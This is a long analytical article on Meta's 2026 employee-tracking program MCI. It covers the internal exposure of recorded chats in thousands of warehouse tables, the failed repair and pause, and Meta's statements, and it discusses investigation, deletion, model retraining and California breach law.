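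This chronology comes almost entirely from Kasriel, who oversaw AI research at Meta and had an interest in making the response look quick. But he also admitted that the first fix failed, which he had no obvious reason to invent.

### From Thursday to Monday

On Monday a Meta engineer issued the security notice about the 45,000 Hive tables. Accounts differ on whether the tables were still open at that point. According to Outlook Business, the engineer warned that the databases "remained exposed". If so, anyone who read the notice could have looked at them. Ticong writes that they "had been accessible", so Meta may already have closed them. The Outlook Business version fits better with a failed repair, but an engineer would have had good reason to close the tables before telling colleagues that their private chats were readable.

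An employee also filed the SEV that preceded the pause. Paul and Singh do not say when, or whether the same person wrote the notice. The employee could have filed it on Thursday, when Meta first discovered the exposure, or on Monday, when the repair turned out to have failed. Business Standard reported in September that an engineer had discovered that the whole company could open the data, but did not say on which of the two days.

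It is unclear whether Meta's own checks caught the failed repair or an employee happened to notice it. A company that tests a repair from an ordinary employee's account, and tests it again the next day, should find out fairly quickly if it has failed. Friday 19 June was Juneteenth, a US federal holiday, and a weekend followed, so a fault left over from Thursday could have remained for three days while few people were at work.

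Meta was still collecting this data four days after learning that it had failed to secure it. A source told Reuters that the tool was still running on Monday afternoon, and a spokesperson said it would take time to switch it off for everyone. If the software that processed the recordings was also still running, any tables that remained open were probably growing.

### How long the tables were open

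The four hours Kasriel cited cover only the time from the discovery to the first repair. Employees may have been able to open the data for longer, but no outlet has reported when the exposure began.

The tables could have been open for at most 58 days before the discovery, because Meta announced the program on 21 April. The actual period must be somewhat shorter, since Meta first had to collect and process the recordings. The tables could also have been open for only a few hours in total, if they opened on Thursday morning, closed that afternoon and opened again on Monday.

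It is also unclear whether the exposure was continuous. If the first repair never worked, or missed some of the tables, employees could have opened private conversations throughout the long weekend. If it worked and something later undid it, the exposure stopped for a time. Meta could probably build a timeline from the dates when staff created the tables and changed their access lists, but it has not published one.

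### The severity grade

According to Quartz, Meta graded the exposure SEV 2, the third-highest level (not the second-highest, as Ynetnews has it).

Reuters' description of a SEV as a "high-priority" report applies to SEVs in general, not to this one's grade. The grade of 2 suggests that Meta considered the exposure serious but not among the worst incidents it could face. None of the reports explains the grade or says whether Meta assigned it before or after learning that the first repair had failed.

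### What Meta said went wrong

In June, The Next Web attributed the exposure to "a permissions problem" and an internal misconfiguration, and Ynetnews attributed it to a "major permissions failure". In a data warehouse, this would normally mean that the access control lists for the tables gave access to people who should not have had it. The software that checks the lists presumably worked as designed and let everyone in because a list or a default setting allowed it.

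Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied to employees' posts and admitted that the implementation of MCI had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. Landymore paraphrases WIRED's reporting here and doesn't quote Bosworth, so Bosworth may have conceded slightly more or less.

Even in paraphrase, the admission is significant because it implies that the review had set a standard for protecting the data and that Meta had not met it. The petitioners had complained in May that nobody would show them a completed review.

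The admission is compatible with Meta's public statement that it had "carefully designed this program with privacy safeguards", because engineers can implement a careful design badly. It is harder to reconcile with Kasriel's statement on 2 June that he was confident in the protections Meta had "put in place at launch", though he may have been right at the time if the tables only became open later that month.

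Bosworth gave a fuller explanation in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, filmed in late June. According to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said that the data was "quite secure" and that very few people had access to it, but that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had "put it in a place it wasn't supposed to go". He said the data was in a transformed state and that Meta didn't think anyone had acted maliciously. The company was "locking the whole thing down" while it worked out the cause.

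To engineers, "downstream" means further along the series of processing steps that data goes through after a company collects it, so Bosworth was describing derived data. That makes it much more likely that Kasriel also meant "derived" in the technical sense.

The memo Meta sent to staff in April promised "very tight access control" over the *raw* data. Meta may have kept that promise as worded, since the original recordings could have stayed with a handful of people while a processed version, including the conversations, was open to the whole company. Few employees would have guessed from the memo that a transcript of their messages might be less protected than the screenshot it came from.

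Bosworth's explanation does not make clear how one researcher's mistake could involve 45,000 tables. The researcher may have run a program that created tables automatically, perhaps a new set every day. Or Bosworth may have simplified, and the engineer's notice may have covered several faults. His explanation also leaves out why Meta's systems accepted the data in the wrong place. With tens of thousands of employees, someone will save something in the wrong folder most days, and safeguards for material this sensitive should have allowed for that.

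### How a new table gets its permissions

When an engineer saves the result of a query as a new Hive table, the new table does not automatically inherit the old table's access list. Its permissions depend on Hive's settings, which administrators can configure to grant certain permissions on every new table. One of Hive's permission systems also has a built-in role called "public" that includes all users, so a single grant to that role opens a table to everyone who can log in to the warehouse. Both features are reasonable, because a company with millions of tables can't have someone review access to each one, and much of what a warehouse holds is harmless.

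Meta has built much on top of Hive, including its own system for managing access, so standard Hive is only a rough guide to Meta's setup. Meta (2025) described that system in a post about AI agents that help employees get access to data. The company organizes the warehouse as a hierarchy, which it compares to nested folders, with tables at the bottom and teams and larger parts of the organization above them. It defines roles that match the hierarchy, so that people get access according to their work.

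Administrators can often set access to a folder once and have it apply to everything inside. Meta doesn't say in the post whether its tables inherit permissions this way. If they do, that would be the easiest way to reconcile Bosworth's account of a single researcher with the 45,000 tables. A program that wrote its output to a folder open to all staff would have made every table open from the start, without anyone editing an access list.

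Meta does have open tables. In the same post, the company describes an agent that helps employees who run into a restricted table by suggesting "unrestricted or less-restrictive tables" instead. This is helpful when the alternative is meant to be open, but the agent might also suggest an open copy of restricted data that someone left in the warehouse by accident. There is no evidence that this happened with MCI.

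Meta was also working on an agent that would set access rules for teams. No report attributes the June failure to such an agent, and Bosworth blamed a researcher.

### An illustration of a repair that fails

The tables, times and settings in this example are invented. The example shows how a competent engineer could restrict access to a table on Thursday, check it, and still find the data open on Monday.

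A table called Snapshots holds screen images from employees' computers, and its access list limits it to six researchers. Every night at 2 a.m., a scheduled job extracts the text from the images and writes it to a table called Chat Text. A second job picks out useful exchanges from Chat Text and writes them to Training Examples. The researcher who set up the jobs did not specify an access list for either new table, so both got their folder's default, which lets all employees read them. A message from a colleague in Dublin about surgery on the 14th is now in all three tables, and any employee can read it in Chat Text or Training Examples.

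On Thursday someone notices that Chat Text is open. An engineer replaces "all employees" on its access list with the six researchers, tries to open it from an ordinary account, gets an error message and reports that the problem is fixed. But Training Examples has its own access list, which nobody has changed, so anyone at the company can still read about the surgery there.

The job then runs again at 2 a.m. on Friday. If it only replaces the rows in the existing table, the engineer's repair stays in place. But many jobs delete the old table and create a new one with the same name, a simple way to avoid leaving old data behind. In that case, the new Chat Text table gets the folder's default permissions, and all employees can read it again.

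| Table | Before the repair | Thursday, after the repair | Friday, after the job runs | Monday, after the lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Six researchers | Six researchers | Six researchers | Six researchers |
| Chat Text | All employees | Six researchers | All employees | Six researchers |
| Training Examples | All employees | All employees | All employees | Six researchers |

A lasting repair takes more than correcting the two lists. The engineer also has to change the folder's default or the settings of the jobs, or the tables will open again the following night. (Stopping the jobs would work too, at the price of stopping the research.)

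Parts of this fit the reports well. The restricted Snapshots table matches the data Bosworth called "quite secure", and the open tables match the transformed data in the wrong place. The default setting is an inference. It would explain how a researcher could expose data accidentally, but the researcher might equally have chosen the wrong group from a menu.

No report says that an overnight job reversed Thursday's repair, so that explanation is conjecture. Scheduled jobs are routine at Meta, and Meta (2026) described a system that loads several petabytes of data about its social network into the warehouse every day. Ticong's statement that the fix "did not hold" might suggest that the repair worked at first, while Outlook Business's statement that it "failed to lock down access" could mean that it never worked. Both outlets were paraphrasing Kasriel, so their wording is very weak evidence.

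There are also more ordinary explanations. The engineers may have removed one group from a list and overlooked a larger group containing the same people. Someone may have saved a personal copy of a table before Thursday. Or the engineers may have missed some of the tables, which seems to me the most likely explanation given how quickly they finished.

### Finding every copy

Engineers have to know that the derived tables exist before they can close them. Meta (2025) described software that can help with this by tracing data from one place to the next, which is called data lineage. Meta logs the queries that employees and programs run in the warehouse and analyzes them to see which table fed which. In one example, a query reads from a table of safety logs and writes to a table of safety training data, and the software records a link between the two.

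Matching data to its source is straightforward when a single query reads the source and writes the output. A separate program probably extracts text from screenshots, so one record shows it reading the images and another shows it writing the text. Meta says it can connect such records using other information, such as the job's identifier.

To find all the copies, an engineer starts from the original table and follows the links. The search stops wherever the software has low confidence in a link, and a person or an automated rule decides whether to include the linked table. Excluding a table also excludes everything made from it. This saves a lot of work, but one wrong decision can make the search miss many tables. In the illustration, an engineer who wrongly excluded Chat Text would never reach Training Examples.

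Data labels can also fail. In a separate post, Meta acknowledged that it used to classify data with software that ran outside developers' normal work, and that late classifications "often led to confusion and unnecessary work". The company has since started recording what data means in a central catalog. It is not known whether MCI's tables had labels, but a new table of chat text that nobody had yet labeled as sensitive would have been easy to overlook.

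Meta's tools for tracing data were established and working at large scale by June. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026), presented on 1 June, describes a Meta system that handles billions of links between pieces of data across its websites, warehouse and AI systems. But the post is about protecting users, and its main example is religious views on Facebook Dating. None of the coverage establishes whether Meta had applied the same tracing to recordings of its own employees, or whether anyone used it on 18 June. Four hours is plenty of time to change an access list, but not much time to trace, review and close everything that researchers had made from two months of recordings.

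The number of tables makes a complete repair difficult even with good tools. If engineers set 99.9% of 45,000 tables correctly, 45 stay open. At 99.99%, four or five stay open. If mistakes were independent across tables, Meta would need an error rate of about one in 65,000 for an even chance of leaving none open. Even 45 open tables could expose nearly as much as all 45,000 if they were the ones containing the conversations.

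Real mistakes are usually not independent, because an engineer would change 45,000 lists with a script, not by hand. The script either works or misses a whole category, such as every table in a folder the engineer didn't know about.

The arithmetic also assumes that Meta had 45,000 tables to repair on Thursday, but that figure comes from Monday's notice. If the engineer was counting tables still open on Monday, Thursday's repair had missed all 45,000, and a few overlooked tables would not explain the failure.

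## Who could see the data and who is known to have looked

Bosworth said that only a handful of people could reach the MCI data where Meta normally kept it. The misplaced copies, however, were open to all Meta staff, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that carried the Reuters report. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* gives the same account, citing Business Insider. Meta has not said how many employees opened the copies.

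### The size of the audience

Meta had about 78,000 employees before it began laying off some 8,000 of them in May. That leaves roughly 70,000 in the second half of June, or a few more if some of the laid-off employees still had working accounts.

Tom's Hardware also calls the exposure company-wide, but it says only that Business Insider's screenshots showed the data was more broadly accessible within Meta than intended. On its own, that description could mean a few hundred extra people or 70,000. The main evidence for company-wide exposure is the engineer's notice that WIRED saw and the documents that Reuters read. The two agree, and Meta did not dispute them.

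MCI recorded contingent workers, but it is not known whether contractors could also open the data. "Anyone inside the company" might include contractors with a company login, or it might be loose wording for full-time staff. Contractors' access would have depended on which group was on the access lists. A setting like Hive's "public" role would have let in every contractor with an account on the warehouse, while a group limited to full-time employees would have kept them out.

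Far fewer than 70,000 people were likely to come across the data, because they had to know how to query the warehouse and then had to find the tables. But Meta employs many engineers and analysts who query tables as part of their jobs, and one of them could have found the chats while looking for text to test software on.

The security notice on Monday 22 June made the exposed tables much easier to find because it alerted employees to the exposure. Outlook Business reported that the tables were still open when the engineer posted the notice. If so, the next few hours may have been the riskiest of the whole exposure.

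### What Meta's statement covers

On the day of the pause, Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed by Meta employees". Meta did not claim that nobody had looked at the data.

"No indication" means that the people handling the incident had not seen signs of misuse. How reassuring that is depends on how hard they had looked. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that someone had snooped. If Meta had already searched its logs thoroughly enough to catch snooping nine times out of ten, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 9%. If its search was so cursory that it would catch snooping only one time in ten, the chance would still be about 47%.

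Clayton did not say which of these was more accurate. The statement includes no count of queries and no indication that the logs were complete or that anyone had examined them.

The word "improperly" narrows the statement further. An engineer who opened a table to check the fault would have had a proper reason. A researcher who used an open table for a project, unaware that Meta had meant to restrict it, would arguably have done nothing improper. Meta might even excuse someone who opened a table by accident, read a few messages and closed it. The statement could be true even if all of these people saw private conversations. "By Meta employees" may also leave out contractors, who are often formally employed by an outside agency.

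Meta was still investigating, and a firmer denial that day would have been less believable, so the wording doesn't mean that Clayton was trying to hide something.

At least one person must have looked at the permissions to find that the tables were open. That person could have written the notice from a table's name, column headings and access list, without reading anyone's messages.

A notice from the state of North Carolina was more careful on this point. The state had mistakenly put a file of employees' names and Social Security numbers on an intranet site that more than 65,000 people used. Its letter, which *Current and former North Carolina state employees notified of unintended exposure* reproduces, said the state had no evidence of access by anyone outside "those involved in the state identification and remediation efforts", and gave the dates of the exposure as 14 May 2020 to 30 July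 2021.

Meta's statement was a comment to reporters on the first day, so it is a little unfair to judge it by the standard of a formal letter. Universiteit Leiden's *Staff members’ personal data was temporarily accessible to colleagues* (2026) is a closer comparison. The Dutch university had made data from staff expense claims searchable by all its staff for a few hours on 5 January. Two days later it told them that its privacy office was investigating "whether data was accessed and, if so, by whom". The university knew no more than Meta did at that stage, but it told staff plainly that it did not yet have the answer.

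In his interview with Thompson, Bosworth said that there was "no breach here" and that Meta did not suspect foul play, but he was explaining how a researcher had misplaced the data. Even if that mistake was innocent, a coworker could have taken advantage of it. The Next Web notes that he recorded the interview in late June, although it came out later, so it does not cover what investigators found afterwards. Business Standard's September account mentioned no findings about access.

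Some employees who criticized Meta did not accuse their colleagues of wrongdoing. One saw no evidence of malicious access but was angry that Meta had not secured the data. This position is reasonable because Meta broke the spirit of its April promise about access once the tables became accessible, whether or not anyone read them.

### What query logs could show

Meta was already collecting much of what an investigator would need to find out who had looked, because its data-tracing software relies on logs of the queries that people and programs run in the warehouse. Access logs had also produced counts in the earlier case involving user passwords.

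A query log typically records which account ran a query, when, on which table, and the text of the query itself. An investigator would probably work through it like this:

1. List every table that held MCI data, including copies.
2. Work out when each table was open, and to whom.
3. Pull every query that touched those tables during that time.
4. Set aside the researchers who had permission, the scheduled jobs, and the engineers who were fixing the fault.
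5. Read what is left, and ask people to explain any query that looks odd.

The first step may well be the hardest, for the same reason the repair was hard. If the investigator overlooks a copy of the data, they won't identify the people who read it there.

The entries below are invented, and use the Chat Text table from the earlier illustration.

| Who ran the query | What it asked for | Likely explanation |
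|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | Every new row, each night | The researcher's own processing |
| An engineer in advertising | The first ten rows, once | Looking for sample data |
| An engineer on the incident | One row, on Thursday afternoon | Testing the repair |
| A sales manager | Every row with the name of someone on the manager's team | Snooping |

A count of queries would be misleading, because the scheduled job might account for thousands of entries and the sales manager for one. A useful public statement would give the number of people who opened the tables without permission and the number of those who searched for something specific.

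Logs also have gaps. Someone might read the underlying files without using the query software, or preview a table in another tool that keeps separate records. Several people might share one account. If an employee copied rows into a spreadsheet, the log would show the copying but not who read the spreadsheet later. The company might also have deleted older entries to save space. For an empty log to be strong evidence that nobody looked, it must cover every way of reading the data for as long as the tables were open.

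Establishing whose messages someone read is even harder, because logs usually keep the query but not the results. Rerunning the query might return different rows if a nightly job had since replaced the table. Deleting the exposed data would prevent further snooping, but it could also remove the best way to tell the people affected what a coworker had seen.

### Opening a table by chance and searching for a name

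In the example, the engineer in advertising and the sales manager both accessed data they should not have seen. The difference between them affects how Meta should treat them and how much harm they were likely to do.

Suppose that Chat Text has a billion rows and one of them is the Dublin colleague's message about surgery. Someone who looks at ten random rows has a one in 100 million chance of seeing it. Someone who searches for the colleague's name will find it at once if the name is in the row, along with everything else in the table that mentions them. (Previews usually show the first few rows rather than random ones, so in practice a few unlucky people's messages might appear again and again while most never appeared at all.)

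People who search also tend to know the person they are searching for. The Dublin colleague's medical news would mean little to an engineer who has never heard of them, but a manager could let it affect a promotion.

Some searches would be hard to judge. An employee who had read the security notice might have searched for their own name to find out what Meta had recorded. That is hardly malicious, but the results would include messages from other people, and an investigator reading the log would have to decide whether the search was improper. A search for "layoff" or "union" would be harder to excuse, although even then the employee might have been checking how bad the exposure was.

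### Whose data it was

Platformer noted that Meta could not run the tool on staff in Europe, but the reports mentioned no geographical limit on who could open the tables. An employee in London, whose laptop was not running the tool, could therefore have read the chats of a colleague in California whose laptop was.

The table below assumes that reports of company-wide access are correct. The last column shows who *could* be in the recordings, because Meta has not published a list of the people affected.

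| Group | Could they open the tables? | Could their data be in them? |
|---|---|---|
| US employees | Yes | Yes, from their own computers |
| Employees elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if they wrote to US colleagues |
| US contingent workers | Unknown | Yes, from their own computers |
| US employees laid off in May | Probably not by June | Yes, from before they left |
| People outside Meta | No | Yes, if they wrote to US staff |

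US employees were the largest group at risk, since the tool ran on most of their computers. People who wrote to them were also at risk. Meta had acknowledged that the tool could capture messages from colleagues abroad. Gmail was on the approved list, so the tool could also have captured emails from suppliers, job applicants or employees' relatives.

Meta's users may also be in the data. Ticong, citing WIRED, reported that a former employee who had taken part in the earlier opposition called the lapse "a mess" and said workers had warned leadership about the risks to customer data as well as their own. Customer data could plausibly have been recorded if, for example, an employee looking into a complaint had a user's details open in a recorded application. The quoted incident documents do not list customer data among the exposed categories.

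Employees could read the internal notice and ask questions about it, but the people who had left in May and anyone outside Meta could not. Meta had told staff that it could not look up one person's records in the MCI data, so contacting these people individually would be difficult. The company might find them by searching the exposed text for names and addresses, but that would mean going through the private conversations again.

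### What the journalists saw

Reporters worked from the security notice, internal screenshots and the incident documentation with its discussion. No reporter describes opening the tables or reading the exposed chats. Their evidence that the whole company had access therefore comes from what people at Meta wrote to each other. Those messages are good evidence of who had permission to see the data, but they provide little evidence of how many employees used that access.

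No exposed chat has turned up in the press, which may be slightly reassuring, because Meta's staff were leaking a lot that spring, including audio of a company-wide meeting, and embarrassing messages between executives would have made a good story. But an employee angry about the invasion of privacy had an obvious reason not to pass colleagues' chats to a newspaper, and a manager who had looked up someone on their own team would have kept quiet.

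## The pause and what Meta did afterwards

### How Meta announced the pause

Meta paused MCI on Monday 22 June, four days after it discovered the exposure. By then the first repair had failed, and reporters were asking about the engineer's security notice.

At first Meta confirmed only that it was investigating. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told reporters that the company had designed the program carefully and had no indication of improper access, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, which drew on the notice and three current employees. Many critical comments appeared on Meta's internal forums that day, and Clayton added to the statement that "we're pausing it while we investigate."

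WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that the pause shocked some Meta employees and that the company told the magazine about it before telling them. TechNadu's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns* credits Business Insider with reporting the pause first. Both accounts can be true, since Meta gave the two outlets the same statement.

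It is unclear what led Meta to pause the program. Quartz writes that an employee's formal incident report led to the pause, while WIRED emphasizes the angry comments that came before it. Press coverage may also have contributed. But the failed repair would have been reason enough, because Meta could no longer assume that its fixes worked.

The recording did not stop at once. Engadget published Washenko's story about the pause at 22:40 UTC (3:40 p.m. in California). According to Reuters's source, MCI was still running that afternoon, so it may well have recorded employees' complaints about the program in Google Chat. No outlet reported when recording stopped on the last laptop.

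### The condition for restarting

Kasriel told employees on Monday that Meta would turn MCI back on only when it was "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls", according to Landymore, citing WIRED.

Three weeks earlier, in his 2 June memo, Kasriel had said that Meta was confident in the program's privacy protections. That confidence proved a poor guide to whether the data was safe, but his new condition relied on it again. He named no test that the controls had to pass and no outside reviewer, so Meta alone would decide when it had met the condition. A condition that employees could check might have required an ordinary staff account to try, and fail, to open every MCI table every day for a month.

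The condition also addressed only one of the employees' complaints. Better access controls would keep coworkers from viewing the recordings, but employees who objected to being recorded at all would still have no choice.

Meta gave no date for a decision. A spokesperson told the BBC that the program was "on pause for now", and TechRadar noted the next day that no one knew how long the pause would last.

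### How employees reacted

Some employees were furious, and some made jokes. One posted a picture of Jim Halpert, a character from the sitcom *The Office*, holding a sign that read "0 days since our last nonsense".

A former employee who had campaigned against MCI told WIRED that "leadership doubled down" when workers raised concerns. The former employee accused Meta's leaders of creating an "authoritarian environment" and no longer respecting or listening to workers. Correcting the access list alone would not resolve this complaint, because employees who think that management ignored them in May have little reason to believe its assurances in June.

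Two current employees spoke anonymously to the BBC for *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*. One called the 30-minute pauses Meta had introduced earlier in June "just an attempt at damage control". The other said that many technical workers were open to improving Meta's models and catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but were angry because the tracking "was forced on us, there was no consent".

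The second employee's objection is milder than the petitioners' demand. A voluntary program might satisfy someone who wants better models but resents being forced to take part, while the petitioners wanted Meta to collect none of this data. Employees opposing the program responded to the 30-minute pauses by demanding that Zuckerberg "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever", according to Business Standard. The BBC's source was giving a personal impression of colleagues, so it is unclear how many employees held the milder view.

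The BBC reported nearly 2,000 signatures on the petition, and Business Standard later reported more than 1,800. Both figures are higher than the 17 June count of over 1,600, so some employees probably signed because of the exposure. Even 2,000 people would be less than 3% of the workforce remaining after the layoffs.

These reports quote or describe the reactions of at most eight people, including the former staff. That count follows Landymore, who attributes "I am incensed" and the complaint that Meta had not locked down the data "as originally promised" to two different employees, while Quartz attributes both to one. WIRED's description of comments pouring in is better evidence that the anger was widespread, though WIRED gives no number.

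Morale at Meta was already poor, for reasons that went beyond MCI. "I've never seen morale here so bad," one of the BBC's sources said. Bosworth told an internal meeting that it was "probably one of the worst it's ever been", according to The Next Web. Someone who had recently left after several years told the BBC that Meta's attempts to catch up on AI felt like "chasing your tail". The company planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI in 2026 while laying off thousands of people and moving others into new teams.

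### Bosworth's second explanation

Bosworth also said in his interview with Thompson that the program had a scientific problem because it was gathering too much of the same thing. He said variance mattered far more for a model than "a high volume of the same thing that gets collapsed into one example".

This makes sense for imitation learning, in which a model learns from its wrong predictions. After enough recordings of people opening their calendars, the model predicts the click correctly and another recording teaches it almost nothing. If 50,000 employees each opened a calendar ten times a day for 40 working days, Meta would have 20 million recordings of nearly the same action. (These numbers are invented, but the real ones could easily be as lopsided.)

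Bosworth then said this was why Meta had expanded the opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after the launch. He called the result an "infinite pause" that employees could use whenever they liked.

That is hard to reconcile with the June reports. Kasriel announced the 30-minute pauses six weeks after the launch and presented them as a response to employees' concerns. An employee might have been able to avoid the tool for an eight-hour day by pressing the pause button 16 times. Bosworth may have meant this, or the exemptions that employees could request.

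His scientific reason for the change is also weak, and employees' objections explain the pause button much better. A pause button reduces the amount of data without making it more varied. It may even make it less varied, because people are more likely to press pause before an unusual private task than before a routine one like opening their calendar. If Meta wanted variety, it could have kept recording everyone and thrown away the duplicates, or asked for volunteers from jobs that the data covered poorly.

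Bosworth defended the use of employee data in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz for the *Big Technology Podcast*, published on 8 July. According to the summary accompanying the transcript, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), he called it "genius" for capturing the long tail of human behavior, meaning the many tasks that each come up only rarely. This fits his complaint about repetition, since he valued the rare tasks and had too many recordings of the common ones. He may have spoken to Kantrowitz before the pause, so the interview is not firm evidence that he wanted to restart the program afterwards.

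Kantrowitz also asked him about employees Meta had assigned to AI puzzles that help train its models. This work produces training data without recording private chats, and Meta could presumably continue it while MCI was off.

### The program's status since June

When The Atlantic released Thompson's interview, the tool was still off and the investigation was continuing, according to The Next Web. Meta declined to comment further.

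In the most recent detailed account of the program's status, Business Insider reported that MCI was still suspended two months after Meta halted it. Business Standard summarized that report on 15 September. Meta described the program as suspended rather than permanently cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no later reports that Meta has restarted or cancelled the program. Meta also does not appear to have published its findings or announced that it has deleted the data. The last firm evidence about the program's status dates from late August. A secret restart on the original scale seems unlikely, because the tool ran on most American employees' laptops and staff had been quick to tell reporters about it. Meta could more easily have resumed quietly with a small group of volunteers, but nothing suggests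 that it has.

Making the program optional would be a substantial change from April, when Bosworth said "there is no opt out." It would meet the objection of the BBC's second source, at least if employees could refuse without harming their careers. That is not guaranteed at a company that has just laid off a tenth of its staff, and employees might reasonably wonder whether managers would see who had declined.

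It also wouldn't give a choice to the other people in a recorded conversation, such as the colleague in Dublin. To solve this, Meta would have to exclude chat and email from the approved list, or remove other people's messages before storing the recordings.

And a choice about future recordings would do nothing about the ones Meta made in the spring, when employees had no choice.

### The recordings Meta already holds

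When Meta switched off the tool, it stopped collecting new data, but everything recorded since April remained unless someone deleted it. Business Standard writes that Meta launched the program within its AI unit "earlier this year" and announced it to employees in April, so some recordings could be older than the announcement.

Bosworth told Thompson that Meta was "locking the whole thing down" until it knew what had happened. This could mean that only investigators could open the data, and researchers would have had to stop training models on it. It could also mean that Meta had removed general staff from the access lists and let the original researchers carry on. The Next Web observed that Bosworth did not say what Meta would do with the data it had already gathered.

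In its quoted statements, Meta did not say that it had stopped using the recordings when it paused the program, though an employee who heard about the pause might have assumed so. Continuing to train models on the recordings would not have broken Meta's April promise about purpose, since training was the one use the company had reserved for itself.

Deleting the data would be harder than pausing the collection. Meta would have to find every copy, and the first repair in June may have gone wrong because it missed some. Backups might also hold the data for weeks or months longer.

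Deleting one person's records would be even harder, because Meta had told staff that it could not look up an individual's records, and a name search would miss messages that don't contain the name. Deleting everything would be more reliable.

Meta had some good reasons not to do that immediately. Investigators needed the tables and their access lists to establish what had gone wrong and whose messages had been open. In the United States, a company that faces or expects a lawsuit also generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and Meta faced a lawsuit over the affair from July. But a company can preserve evidence without leaving it available to its researchers, by keeping a sealed copy that only investigators and lawyers can open.

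If Bosworth was right about the repetition, Meta would also have lost less by deleting most of the recordings. A few thousand examples of someone opening a calendar would be as useful as 20 million. The recordings most worth keeping would be the unusual ones, but those are often also the easiest to trace to a person, since perhaps only one person on a team arranges a month of medical leave.

### Models trained on the data

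If Meta trained a model on the recordings, deleting every table would not change the model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, and each example can slightly affect many of them. The trained model has no row for the surgery message that an engineer could find and remove.

In most cases the model would learn something general from the message, such as where the reply box usually is, rather than store the message in readable form. But language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and can reproduce them, especially if they appeared many times. Meta promised to mask screen content during training, which was meant to prevent this. If the masking worked, a trained model would reveal little about any individual, though employees might still object that Meta had used their work without their consent.

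Masking may not have covered everything. The incident documents list "full prompts and transcriptions" among the exposed data, and Bosworth said this data had already been transformed, so readable text had survived at least one stage of processing. Meta may have planned to mask it later, just before training.

The surest way to remove the recordings' influence is to return to a version of the model saved before it learned from them and repeat the later training without them. How much training is lost depends on when developers added the recordings. If they had trained a model on general text for three months and then on the recordings for four days, they could return to the version from the end of the third month and lose four days of training. If they had mixed the recordings in from the first week, they would have to repeat almost all three months.

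Developers can use cheaper methods that train the finished model further so that it stops producing particular material, but these are harder to trust. The model may have lost the information, or it may only have become less likely to produce it for the prompts they tried. Training another model on the first one's output can also pass on the material's influence, so developers would need to know which later models had learned from the first.

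All of this may be unnecessary, because Meta has not confirmed that it trained any model on MCI data, and two months is not long for a program of this size. But a researcher was already working with a processed version of the data in June, and Bosworth knew enough about the recordings to complain that they were repetitive, though he could have learned that by counting similar recordings, without training a model. It would be a little surprising if Meta had collected the data for two months, and considerably strained its relations with its staff by doing so, without trying at least a small experiment.

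## Whether the law treats an internal exposure as a data breach

Bosworth said in June that there was "no breach here". He may be right under California's breach-notification law, where a breach depends on whether someone acquired the data. He is probably wrong under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if it applies, because Ireland's regulator has already treated Meta employees merely being able to open data as a breach.

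### California's duty to notify

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code requires a business to notify California residents if an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if the business reasonably believes this has happened. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text.

The section does not define "acquired". An employee who copied a table of chats to a laptop would surely have acquired it, but someone who read one message on the screen might not have. If the table was accessible but nobody looked at it, then almost certainly nobody acquired it.

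Meta would not need proof that someone had acquired the data before it had to give notice, since a reasonable belief is enough. It also could not withhold notice because a curious coworker was unlikely to do much damage. California's statute has no harm threshold, according to *California*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The statute also makes an exception for employees who acquire personal information in good faith and for the purposes of the business, provided that the information "is not used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure". In the invented query log, the advertising engineer who opened ten rows looking for sample data would probably qualify. Read literally, though, the exception would no longer apply if the engineer then used those rows to test software. The sales manager who searched for members of their own team would not qualify, because snooping on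 subordinates is not a purpose of the business.

The statute defines personal information narrowly, as either a person's name combined with an item from a list, or a username or email address together with the password or security answer that opens the account. Much of what angered employees is not on the list.

| Material | Does the statute cover it? | Did the incident documents list it? |
|---|---|---|
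| A performance review | No | Yes, as "people & performance data" |
| A chat complaining about a manager | No | Yes, as "private conversations" |
| A named person's message about their own surgery | Yes, as medical information | Not specifically, though some chats probably included health news |
| A name with a Social Security number | Yes | No |
| A username with its password | Yes | No |

Most of the material that Meta's own documents describe falls outside the statute, and nobody has confirmed that the exposed data included anything the statute covers. The statute also requires notice only to California residents, so the colleague in Dublin would not get one under it, however many people had read about the operation.

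Meta could not safely rely on encryption even if an employee's disputed finding that MCI stored data unencrypted was wrong. The statute counts data as encrypted only if it is unreadable "to an unauthorized person", and coworkers on a faulty access list could have read encrypted tables too.

Since 1 January 2026, California law has given businesses 30 days from discovering a breach to notify people, as Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains. Meta discovered the exposure on 18 June, so the deadline would have been 18 July. The law allows extra time to work out the scope of a breach and secure systems, and the failed first repair would have given Meta a reason to ask for it. A business that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general within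 15 days.

No report mentions a notice from Meta. The company may have concluded that nobody had acquired anything the statute covers. Whether the exposure was a breach depends on whether someone without permission took such data. Meta's query logs might show this, but Meta has not disclosed whether it happened.

### The right to sue over poor security

Section 1798.150 of the California Consumer Privacy Act lets people sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security leads to "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" of their unencrypted personal information, according to the text on FindLaw. The section takes its definition of personal information from another statute, with a list much like the one above, so an employee whose performance review was exposed would again have no claim.

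The phrase about access can be read in two ways. It may always require unauthorized access, together with exfiltration (copying data out), theft or disclosure. This reading would help Meta, because nobody has shown that anyone opened the tables improperly. Or disclosure alone may be enough, and an employee could then argue that Meta disclosed the chats by making them available to some 70,000 coworkers. Meta could reply that nothing is disclosed until somebody sees it.

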